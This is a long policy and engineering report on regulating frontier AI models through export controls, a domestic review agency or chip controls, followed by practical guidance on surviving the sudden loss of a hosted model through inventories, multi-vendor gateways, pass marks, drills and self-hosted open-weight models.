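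A finding is easier to contain than a model because few people know it at first, its owners can say exactly what they are withholding, and nobody else loses a useful product. Anthropic had published four papers on another branch of cryptography only days before, so it was withholding particular results rather than the whole subject. The restriction resembles a researcher telling a router's manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public.

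Secrecy gains time only if nobody else finds the same weakness. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A competitor with an equally good model could repeat the work without seeing the withheld papers.

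The answer to her is that the secret need only last until people replace the vulnerable systems. US officials urged a faster switch that same week (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). But replacing cryptography is slow. Web servers still accepted the weak export ciphers of the 1990s about 15 years after the rules ended. The agency that asked for secrecy also intercepts foreign communications, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses to last. A fixed disclosure date, with an outside body to approve any extension, would reduce that conflict of interest.

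### A safety law for every user

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for a domestic law. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review. It could then order temporary restrictions, and would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review its orders.

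He would match the remedy to the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

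Anthropic supports a law of this general kind. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers had found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic therefore objected in June to the evidence and the procedure, while accepting that a government may stop a model.

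Some officials have been sympathetic too. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was studying a security review before release, and compared it to the approval of new drugs. But the order the President signed in June was voluntary. Lawfare notes that even supporters of regulation worry that licensing could stifle innovation while American companies compete with China.

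Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on deployed models, favor regulation at home and point to China's own record in response to this worry. Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that an industry can grow under compulsory review, but weaker evidence about a test of hacking abilities, because the Chinese assessment also serves to control political content.

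Another objection is that the industry would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the June order was worse, because one company's private report reached a cabinet secretary and led to a worldwide shutdown without independent checks or a public record. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from taxes instead of industry fees, and require it to publish unclassified findings. These protections are useful, but a captured agency could still quietly favor the same companies for years, so he goes too far in saying that an agency must carry less risk of capture than the present system.

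Money may be the bigger problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a similar proposal, under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. Rasser's plan has the same weakness, because restrictions would lapse when the agency missed a deadline.

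Rasser argues that a 72-hour review is feasible because the agency would be checking one reported exploit against tests it had already run before release. This is realistic for a simple report like Amazon's, since CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers. Establishing how far a jailbreak extends would take longer. In that case, a temporary order could last until the written decision, up to 30 days later, which is longer than the 18-day shutdown in June. The improvement would come from narrower restrictions and a duty to give evidence, not necessarily from speed.

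A statute would also make export controls easier for the government to defend in court. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

Narrower bills are already before Congress. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous abilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department. Both would apply to developers regardless of who their users are, but neither would create the full review that Rasser wants.

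### Controlling chips instead

The last option is to control the machines that run a model instead of the model file. Chips are easier to control than a file because they are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. Cody, who thinks controls on models cannot work, accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China's access to computing power. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule extended hardware controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

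American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the usual objections: smuggling, uneven enforcement among allies, new ways around the rules and lost sales for American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and call the chip controls a cautionary tale. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of restrictions, and that the controls pushed China to build cheaper, open alternatives.

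The two sides are measuring different things. A country can have fewer good chips than it wants and still train better models each year by using the chips it has efficiently. Without the controls, the gap might have closed sooner, or Chinese companies might have felt less pressure to use chips efficiently. Comparing models from before and after the controls isn't enough to tell which. American policy has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers more computing power.

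Chip controls may affect China's next models, but they do little about a model that already exists. They would not have closed the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Their advantage is that they do not restrict ordinary customers.

### The same six situations under each option

The table assumes that each law works as its supporters intend. The dual-use column assumes that model weights are listed under present law, without the Remote Access Security Act.

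| Situation | Munitions control | Dual-use listing | Control of answers | Domestic safety law | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agent steals the weights | A crime, but the copy is gone | A crime, but the copy is gone | No effect once the thief runs the model | Can require better security beforehand | Running the copy on a large scale costs more |
| An accountant in Madrid uses an API | Probably needs approval | No license | Ordinary answers stay free | Can continue if the model passed review | No effect |
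| A foreign attacker uses an API | Forbidden, if the provider recognizes the attacker | Weights protected, access open | Blocks exploits that the filter detects | Requires safeguards against the attack | No effect |
| An American criminal uses an API at home | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed, though a filter may block the answer | Requires the same safeguards | No effect |
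| An American developer publishes weights | Needs approval first | Depends on whether the entry exempts publication | Cannot control later answers | Can require a review first | Limits large-scale use only |
| Foreign rivals already sell the ability | Customers can switch | Customers can switch, unless the entry exempts the model | Other models still give the answer | Covers rivals' models only where US law applies | May slow the rivals' next model |

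Export law fails most clearly against American criminals, because it applies only when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. Under the June order, an American planning to attack a hospital in Ohio needed no license to use Fable 5, but a nurse from Manila working in that hospital could not have used it even to write a letter.

Suppose a provider has a million users, half of them foreign persons. Of these million users, 100 are attackers, including 60 foreign persons. A perfect nationality check would remove those 60 along with 499,940 honest customers, more than 8,000 for each attacker removed. The other 40 attackers would keep their accounts.

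The United States still has a reason to treat some foreigners differently. American police can search a criminal's home in Ohio and arrest him, but they cannot arrest a military intelligence officer in Moscow. Foreign intelligence services may also have more money and patience than most criminals. These differences justify rules aimed at particular governments and the companies that work for them, but not a rule for every foreigner.

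Open-weight models are a problem for all five options. An American law can delay publication by an American developer, subject to the free-speech questions that Vagle raises. Once a foreign developer has published an equally capable model, the government can only use the chokepoints that Khawam describes, such as computing power, and help defenders fix their software faster.

Congress could combine a dual-use listing for unpublished weights with a domestic law governing access, and keep munitions control for models built or trained for military use. The accountant in Madrid could then keep working, and the criminal in Ohio would face the same safeguards as an attacker abroad. Customers could still lose a model at short notice, because even under Rasser's plan the agency could restrict it within about three days of a serious report.

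## How customers lose a model, and designs that use several vendors

A company that builds on a hosted model can lose it through a government order, a vendor's business decision, a change in the company's own ownership or the model's routine retirement. The company's options then depend more on what it has lost than on why. It may have lost one model, everything from one vendor, service for one class of users, or all models from one country.

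### What disappears

The June 2026 order cut off two versions of one model. Anthropic kept its other models running, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. Buying the same model through another company did not help. Amazon's cloud service, which resells Claude, revoked both versions for all users in all regions, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

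In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all of its direct supply of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice, according to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, which now owns Windsurf. Other companies that host Claude had some capacity to sell, but not enough. Windsurf removed free users' access to the models unless they brought their own API key, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the main reason for the cut was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and also mentioned limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). By mid-July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

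Anthropic already refused to serve certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organization, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A software company in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese company raised its stake from 45 to 55 percent.

The widest loss would be of every model from one country at once. OpenAI's 2024 block on China came closest, though it involved only one vendor. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but developers there could still reach its models by API. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI warned them in late June that it would start blocking this traffic in July, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* confirms that it did. The developers had about two weeks to switch to another vendor, and two Chinese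 vendors, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, urged them to move to their products.

| What the customer has lost | Same model from another cloud | Another model from the same vendor | Another vendor in the same country | Open-weight model on the customer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, withdrawn everywhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One vendor | Perhaps, if another host has spare capacity | No | Yes | Yes |
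| Service for a class of users | Usually not | Usually not | Only if its rules differ | Usually |
| All models of one country | No | No | No | Yes, if the customer already has the weights |

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

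On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from doing any business with Anthropic. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider.

In letters dated March 3, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the department exclude the company's products from its systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On March 6, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products.

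Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with the company.

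On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

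The surviving designation covers Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor puts it there. An engineering firm may therefore use Claude for a commercial client but not in those systems. If the firm's software chooses a model based only on who the user is, an engineer who works on both commercial and Pentagon projects will eventually send a request to the wrong model.

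### How late most applications move

Ordinary retirements are far more common than government orders and give better evidence of how well customers prepare. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search found 5,139 changes that matched official retirements. Among moves off models that had shut down by the time of the study, an estimated 82 percent came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

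That figure overstates how many working products failed. Two reviewers checked a sample and found that only 40 percent of the genuine late moves repaired a live application. In another 45 percent there was no mention of breakage, perhaps because nobody was using the application. However, popular projects were late as often as obscure ones, and projects that faced a second retirement were late as often as they had been for the first.

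Far fewer moves were late when customers had longer notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, and about 13 percent of the moves away from it were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice for three older Claude models, and 86 to 97 percent of the moves away from them were late. In June 2026 customers got no advance notice.

Programmers had to edit source code in 94 percent of the moves, usually because they had written the model's name into it. Some applications also hid the failure. One that identified dog breeds showed every user "Golden Retriever" instead of an error message.

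Only 3 percent of the moves happened in applications that already had a gateway or something similar. A gateway is a software layer between an application and its models that routes each request to one of them. It makes the change easier, but these applications moved late about as often as the others, so a gateway does not ensure that the change happens in time.

### The inventory, the gateway and the records

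Preparation starts with an inventory of every place where the company uses a model. It covers direct calls from the company's own code and indirect calls from products it has bought, such as a translation tool or a coding assistant, and from scheduled jobs that nobody monitors. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's alert on the June order, also tells companies to check aliases, routing rules and test systems. An alias is a name that can point to whatever model is newest. An application using one could have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone at the company deciding to, then failed on June 12.

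For each use, the inventory should record:

- the exact model, any alias and the company that hosts it
- the API key and the employee responsible for it
- the users, their countries and the projects they work on
- the model's retirement date
- the approved substitutes and what each may do

Separate keys for separate applications make this much easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who wanted to comply with OpenAI's regional block in 2024 but had several keys and could not tell which ones carried the forbidden traffic. Each model's retirement date belongs in the inventory because a substitute may soon be retired too. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on Monday, June 15, 2026, so a customer who, on the Friday night before, had replaced Fable 5 with one of them would have lost the substitute within three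 days.

With a gateway, the application requests a function, such as "answer a support question", and the gateway looks up which model currently performs it. If that model returns several errors in a row, the gateway stops using it and sends requests to the next model on the list. It retries the failed model only occasionally, so that thousands of repeated requests do not clog the system.

The gateway must watch for refusals and model switches as well as errors, because a refusal can look like a successful reply and a vendor may send a request to a weaker model. Fable 5 at first made this switch invisibly for some requests about building AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, Anthropic made the switch visible and had the API return a reason. The gateway should therefore log which model produced each answer.

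A gateway also needs a substitute model to switch to. IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that on June 13 requests for Fable 5 failed on a gateway run by Netlify, a web hosting company. The gateway itself needs a second copy on separate servers, because every request passes through it.

The company should keep conversations, uploaded files and an agent's notes from earlier tasks in its own database. If they exist only in a vendor's system, the substitute model will have no record of the customer. The company should also keep the original text of documents it has prepared for search. Many search systems turn documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a different model generally can't use.

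### Whether prompts and agents transfer

A new model may also need a new version of the prompt, the written instructions that an application sends with a request, though the old one often works well enough. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), however, reports an average fall of 1.4 percent on 400 reasoning questions.

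Averages like these can hide a complete failure, so a company can't tell from them whether its own prompt will work on another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts shortened for each of six models on the other five. Most worked, but at one setting the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on every other model.

Agents are harder to move to another model because they depend on a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model). In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) raised one model's success rate on software repairs from 34 to 41 percent by changing only the harness. A substitute model with a poor harness may therefore look worse than it is.

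Harnesses often help models they were not built for. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of all six other models tested, by 4 to 23 percentage points. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's score on coding tasks by 17.3 points but Gemini 3.7 Flash's by only 0.3. Both papers compared the borrowed harness with a basic one. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) compared borrowed skills with skills developed for the receiving model, and found that the borrowed skills helped, but less than the model's own.

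A fallback model is often weaker than the usual one and may fail with instructions that the usual model can follow. *Skill Transfer* (2026) explains that strong agents fill in steps that written instructions leave out, while weak agents skip those steps and fail. *ExpHarness* (2026) also found a gap when a small model used a harness learned with a large one. The fallback's instructions should therefore spell out steps that the usual model takes without being told.

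Small differences in how reliably models follow instructions can also matter at scale. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that three models kept to their instructions after pressure in 97.1, 94.5 and 93.8 percent of tests. Over 10,000 such tests, the worst model would lapse 330 more times than the best, which may be tolerable in a writing assistant but not in an agent that issues refunds.

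Builders can keep company facts and policies in one shared file, and the tool definitions, examples and detailed steps in a separate file for each model. When a policy such as the refund limit changes, an engineer edits it only once.

### A pass mark for each substitute

The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for customer-service staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose a successor. They started with models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost, then eliminated candidates in stages.

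- **Format:** Both of OpenAI's open-weight models failed because they could not reliably produce the structured output that the software needed. Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.
- **Correctness:** Three models failed because the team could not be confident that they matched or beat the old one.
- **Speed:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better answers than the old model but took too long.
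- **Style:** Qwen3-32B used more unwanted phrases with its reasoning mode on, so the team turned it off.

Of the five finalists, only Qwen3-32B was available in every region Verint needed, but it could not process files. The team chose it for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files. They also rewrote the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

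Verint used an AI model to grade most answers, and people graded a sample to see how often it was wrong. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted 90.5 percent of correct answers and 37.5 percent of wrong ones. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, the grader will report about:

0.905*p* + 0.375(1 − *p*) = 0.375 + 0.53*p*

A true fall of 10 points in correctness would therefore appear as a fall of only 5.3. A company that allows its substitute model to score five points lower with such a grader is accepting a true fall of more than nine. Casey and colleagues corrected for the grader's errors and for the small number of questions before they compared models.

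Pass marks should differ by function. A support assistant might need valid output in every test and a corrected score within two points of the usual model's. For refunds, the company might require no policy violations in 300 attempts. Even then, the true violation rate could be up to about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so a person should still approve large refunds.

The tests take time to build, but they remain useful for later moves. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, a software company, needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, and a couple of weeks once it had a structured set of tests.

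### Capacity, reduced functions and drills

A substitute that passes every test is of little use if its vendor won't accept enough requests. Windsurf had other suppliers in 2025 but could not get enough capacity from them in less than a week. After a widely used model shuts down, many customers will want the same few substitutes at once. A company can reserve capacity by contract, or send perhaps 10 percent of its normal traffic to the second vendor all year. The regular traffic also reveals problems that a test suite misses, but the company still needs an agreement that lets it increase the volume quickly.

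A builder can buy less capacity if it decides in advance what to switch off. A support application could first stop summarizing old conversations, then answer common questions from stored text, and finally offer a search page and a form that a person answers later. Customers would get worse service, but they could still report a missing parcel.

Teams should use drills to check that these designs work. Every three months, someone should block the main model at the gateway without warning the on-call engineer, and measure how long the switch takes and how many requests fail. At least one drill a year should block the whole vendor, including its login system and stored files, because the team may depend on them to make the switch. For example, the instructions for switching vendors may be in a document that only the blocked vendor's assistant can open.

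### A Friday evening shutdown

A hypothetical American retailer uses Fable 5 in a support application that handles 20 chats a minute, answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The table gives a timeline for the application on the evening of June 12, in Eastern Time, combining the vendors' real notices with invented actions by the retailer.

| Time | Without the design | With the design |
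|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order; the retailer knows nothing | The same |
| 8:50 | Anthropic posts a notice; nobody at the retailer sees it | A program that watches vendors' status pages alerts the engineer on call |
| 8:55 | Chats continue on Fable 5 | She checks the inventory and finds four uses: chats, refunds, a nightly report and a translation tool the retailer bought |
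| 9:02 | No change | She sends 5 percent of chats to Claude Opus 4.8 and starts a 50-question test |
| 9:10 | No change | The test passes, and she moves all chats; refunds over $100 now wait for a person |
| 9:26 | Amazon posts its own notice | She removes Amazon's copy of Fable 5 from the gateway's list |
| 10:00 | Fable 5 stops; the application hides the error and asks customers to try again | Chats continue; the translation tool fails, so the application offers those customers a form |
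| 10:45 | 900 chats have failed, but the dashboard counts each apology as a reply | Staff work through the waiting refunds |
| 11:20 | A manager notices the complaints and phones an engineer | No further action |
| 11:50 | The engineer changes the model's name, but the new model rejects an old setting | No further action |
| 12:15 a.m. | Chats return after 2,700 failures; refunds still fail because another file names Fable 5 | The nightly report runs on Opus 4.8 |
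| Saturday | The engineer repairs refunds with a prompt nobody has tested on the new model | The team tests a second vendor in case the trouble spreads |

IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, which appeared more than an hour before users reportedly lost access. Without that hour's warning, the gateway would have switched automatically after the first few errors at 10:00, and some customers would have waited a few extra seconds. The unprepared retailer was still quick compared with the late fixes in Kim's study, only 9 percent of which came within a week of the shutdown.

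Opus 4.8 is a convenient first substitute because the retailer already has the account and the contract. But on June 23, while Fable 5 was still offline, several other Claude models returned errors, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026). The retailer would have needed its second vendor that day, although engineers put a fix in place about half an hour after the first notice.

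### The arithmetic of shared failure

Illustrative numbers show how much each additional vendor helps. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance per year of becoming unavailable for reasons of its own. Call this chance *q*. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance, *c*, of an order that removes all the vendors together. If the separate losses are independent, a customer with *n* vendors loses all of them in a given year with probability:

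*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

| Vendors | Calculation | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 | 5.95% |
| Two | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² | 1.25% |
| Three | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ | 1.01% |

Adding a second vendor removes almost four-fifths of the risk, and a third lowers it by less than another quarter of a percentage point. No number of vendors can bring the risk below 1 percent, because the shared order affects them all.

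A self-hosted model, an open-weight model on hardware that the customer owns or rents, can reduce that remaining risk. If it fails independently 2 percent of the time when the customer needs it, the two-vendor figure falls from 1.25 percent to 0.025 percent (1.25% × 0.02), or about one year in 4,000. If nobody has tested the self-hosted model and it fails half the time, the figure is 0.62 percent, 25 times as high.

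Nobody knows the values of *q* and *c*, and they differ between customers. For a company with a Chinese majority owner, *c* may be far above 1 percent, because several American vendors could exclude it for the same reason. Adding a vendor in another country would lower *c*, because one government's order would be less likely to stop both vendors. The formula counts two losses in the same year even if they are months apart, so it overstates the danger from short interruptions.

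Two vendors are not independent if they rely on the same thing. A purchasing department would have counted Anthropic and Amazon as two suppliers of Fable 5, but both stopped supplying it on the same evening.

### Barred users and controlled models

A fallback must never send a barred user to a controlled model. Suppose a new order requires a license before foreign persons may use Fable 5, and this time Anthropic keeps serving Americans. A company sends its American staff to Fable 5 and its Canadian engineers to Google's Gemini. If Gemini fails and the gateway checks only whether a model is working, it will immediately send the Canadians' questions to Fable 5, and the company may break the law.

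The gateway has to check permission before availability:

1. Identify the person and the project behind the request, including a request from a scheduled task.
2. Remove every model that this person or project may not use. If the person's status is unknown, remove all controlled models.
3. Choose the best working model from those that remain.
4. If none remains, offer a reduced function or refuse the request.

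The same check keeps Claude out of a contractor's Pentagon systems, and it must also apply to products that choose a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig warns that a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer acts, and that foreign staff can reach a controlled model indirectly through a company's own tools. It advises companies to record when they suspended access and which substitute they used. Each drill should include a test account for a barred user, and the drill fails if a controlled model answers that account even once.

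A company's promises to its customers can also limit which substitute models it may use. A hospital's contract, for example, may name the companies that can process its patients' records or require the records to stay in Europe. The company should get the hospital's consent to a second vendor when they sign the contract, because the people who can approve one probably won't be available if the company loses its model on a Friday night.

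### What the design costs

Each additional model a company uses requires more testing. Verint's test sets held 451 questions in total. A company that reran that many each week would collect 23,452 answers a year from one model and 70,356 from three. Software can grade most of them, but people have to investigate the failures and maintain a separate set of instructions for each model.

Using a second vendor also means that another company holds customers' data, with its own staff, storage rules and risk of a breach. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The retailer can test the second vendor with invented conversations and send it real ones only in an emergency. That protects customers better, but the retailer loses the evidence that regular live traffic would provide.

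The third drawback is that an application that uses only what every vendor supports may have to do without one vendor's memory system, file handling or fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples). But using those features makes a later move harder. In Kim's study, the median move added 6 lines of code for an application that only sent prompts, 63 for an agent and 693 for an application with a fine-tuned model.

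A company does not have to accept these drawbacks for every function. The retailer could use one vendor's special features for its nightly report, which can wait until Monday, and keep chats and refunds simple enough to run on either vendor's model.

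## Running open-weight models on one's own hardware

A company that self-hosts an open-weight model can keep using it after every vendor cuts the company off. By December 2026 the best open-weight models came close to closed models in office work and ordinary programming, but were far behind in scientific work and very long projects. Running them also requires a server full of expensive accelerators, the chips that run large models. Keeping such a server idle for emergencies makes sense for few companies, but keeping a tested copy of the weights on disk costs very little.

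### What a downloaded file protects against

In early November 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of its strongest model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Once a company has downloaded the weights to its own hardware, neither Moonshot nor a government can switch that copy off remotely. The copy also has no retirement date, so the company can choose when to replace it.

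A government can still forbid a company to use a model it has downloaded. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If that became a rule, an engineering firm's copy of the Chinese model Kimi would still run, but the firm could not use it on Pentagon contracts.

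The developer can also stop publishing new versions. China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public, so a foreign company could keep the model it has. But it would have no right to the next version, and its model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Companies can also lose access to rented hardware. In November TechNode carried a report that Oracle had canceled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under US pressure. A company that owns its machines avoids this risk but has to pay for them long before it needs them.

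### The open models and their licenses

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the best closed models at the end of October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59 and 58. The best open-weight model scored 47.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Who needs more than the standard license |
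|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 47 | Under the license of its predecessor, Kimi K3: hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 38 | Hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), China | 32 | Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model; they need a security review |
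| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | Any company that sells access to models |

*Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the scores and terms for Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026) gives the terms for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, also scored 32.

Under these licenses, a hosting company is one that lets customers send their own requests to the model. A retailer that builds Ergo into its support chat does not count as one. It is less clear whether a company counts if users of its product can type almost anything. Under Mistral's license, the answer depends on whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", but the license does not define the phrase, so Cornelißen advises companies in this position to ask Mistral first.

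Amazon also attaches conditions on use. It has not designed or tested Ergo for purposes that European law treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and a company that builds such a product bears the risk alone. Amazon requires human oversight for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. A company should read these terms before it needs the model, because legal approval of the license may take longer than starting a server.

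### Which work a substitute can do

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open and closed models on 12 tests. Five of them illustrate how much the gap depends on the work:

| Kind of work | Test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | DeepSWE | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Professional tasks | AutomationBench-AA | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, 76.4 |
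| Software work from Amazon's own businesses | AI SWE | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| Scientific work | Terminal-Bench Science | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Very long projects | Ultra Long Horizon | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

An open model is therefore a realistic substitute in applications that answer customers, sort email, summarize documents or fix ordinary bugs. It is a poor substitute in an agent that works alone on a large program for many hours. Ergo also accepts only text, so an application that processes photographs or screenshots needs another model, such as Mistral Large 4.

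Amazon wrote the AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon tests, which makes them weaker evidence that Ergo is better than Kimi. They are better evidence of the gap between open and closed models, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails closed models.

Different testers can also get different results for the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mistral reports 41 percent for its model, while Amazon reports 30 percent for it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi reports 65.7 percent and Amazon 63.3. Differences in the harness, the software that runs the model through the tasks, may explain part of these gaps.

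An open-weight model can match closed models on one version of a test and fall well behind them on a harder version. In August GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, about level with Claude Fable 5, according to IT之家. By late October it scored 32 on version 5 of the index, and the best closed models scored almost twice as much. Version 5 probably contains more of the difficult work on which closed models lead; the model itself had not become worse.

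For a company planning a fallback, it may be more useful to compare Ergo with Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on when they lost access on June 12. Ergo scored higher on 11 of Amazon's 12 tests. If a similar order came in December, a company with a working copy of Ergo could have a better substitute than those customers had.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory for the weights alone follows from a short formula:

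memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Developers shrink models to these sizes by rounding the parameters, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A common server has eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit version fits with about 128 GB to spare.

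That may not be enough, because the server also stores intermediate results for every token of every open conversation. The amount depends on the model's design. If it is 100 kilobytes per token, each open support chat of 20,000 tokens, including the company's policies, needs 2 GB.

If each chat lasts ten minutes, the retailer with 20 new chats a minute has about 200 open at once and needs 400 GB of working memory. The 8-bit version leaves room for 64 chats. The 4-bit version leaves 628 GB, enough for about 314. A single request of a million tokens, which several of these models accept, would use 100 GB.

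Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, partly because developers keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its 4-bit version takes up 626 GB instead of the predicted 550 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. The 8-bit version takes up 1,170 GB and doesn't fit on the server.

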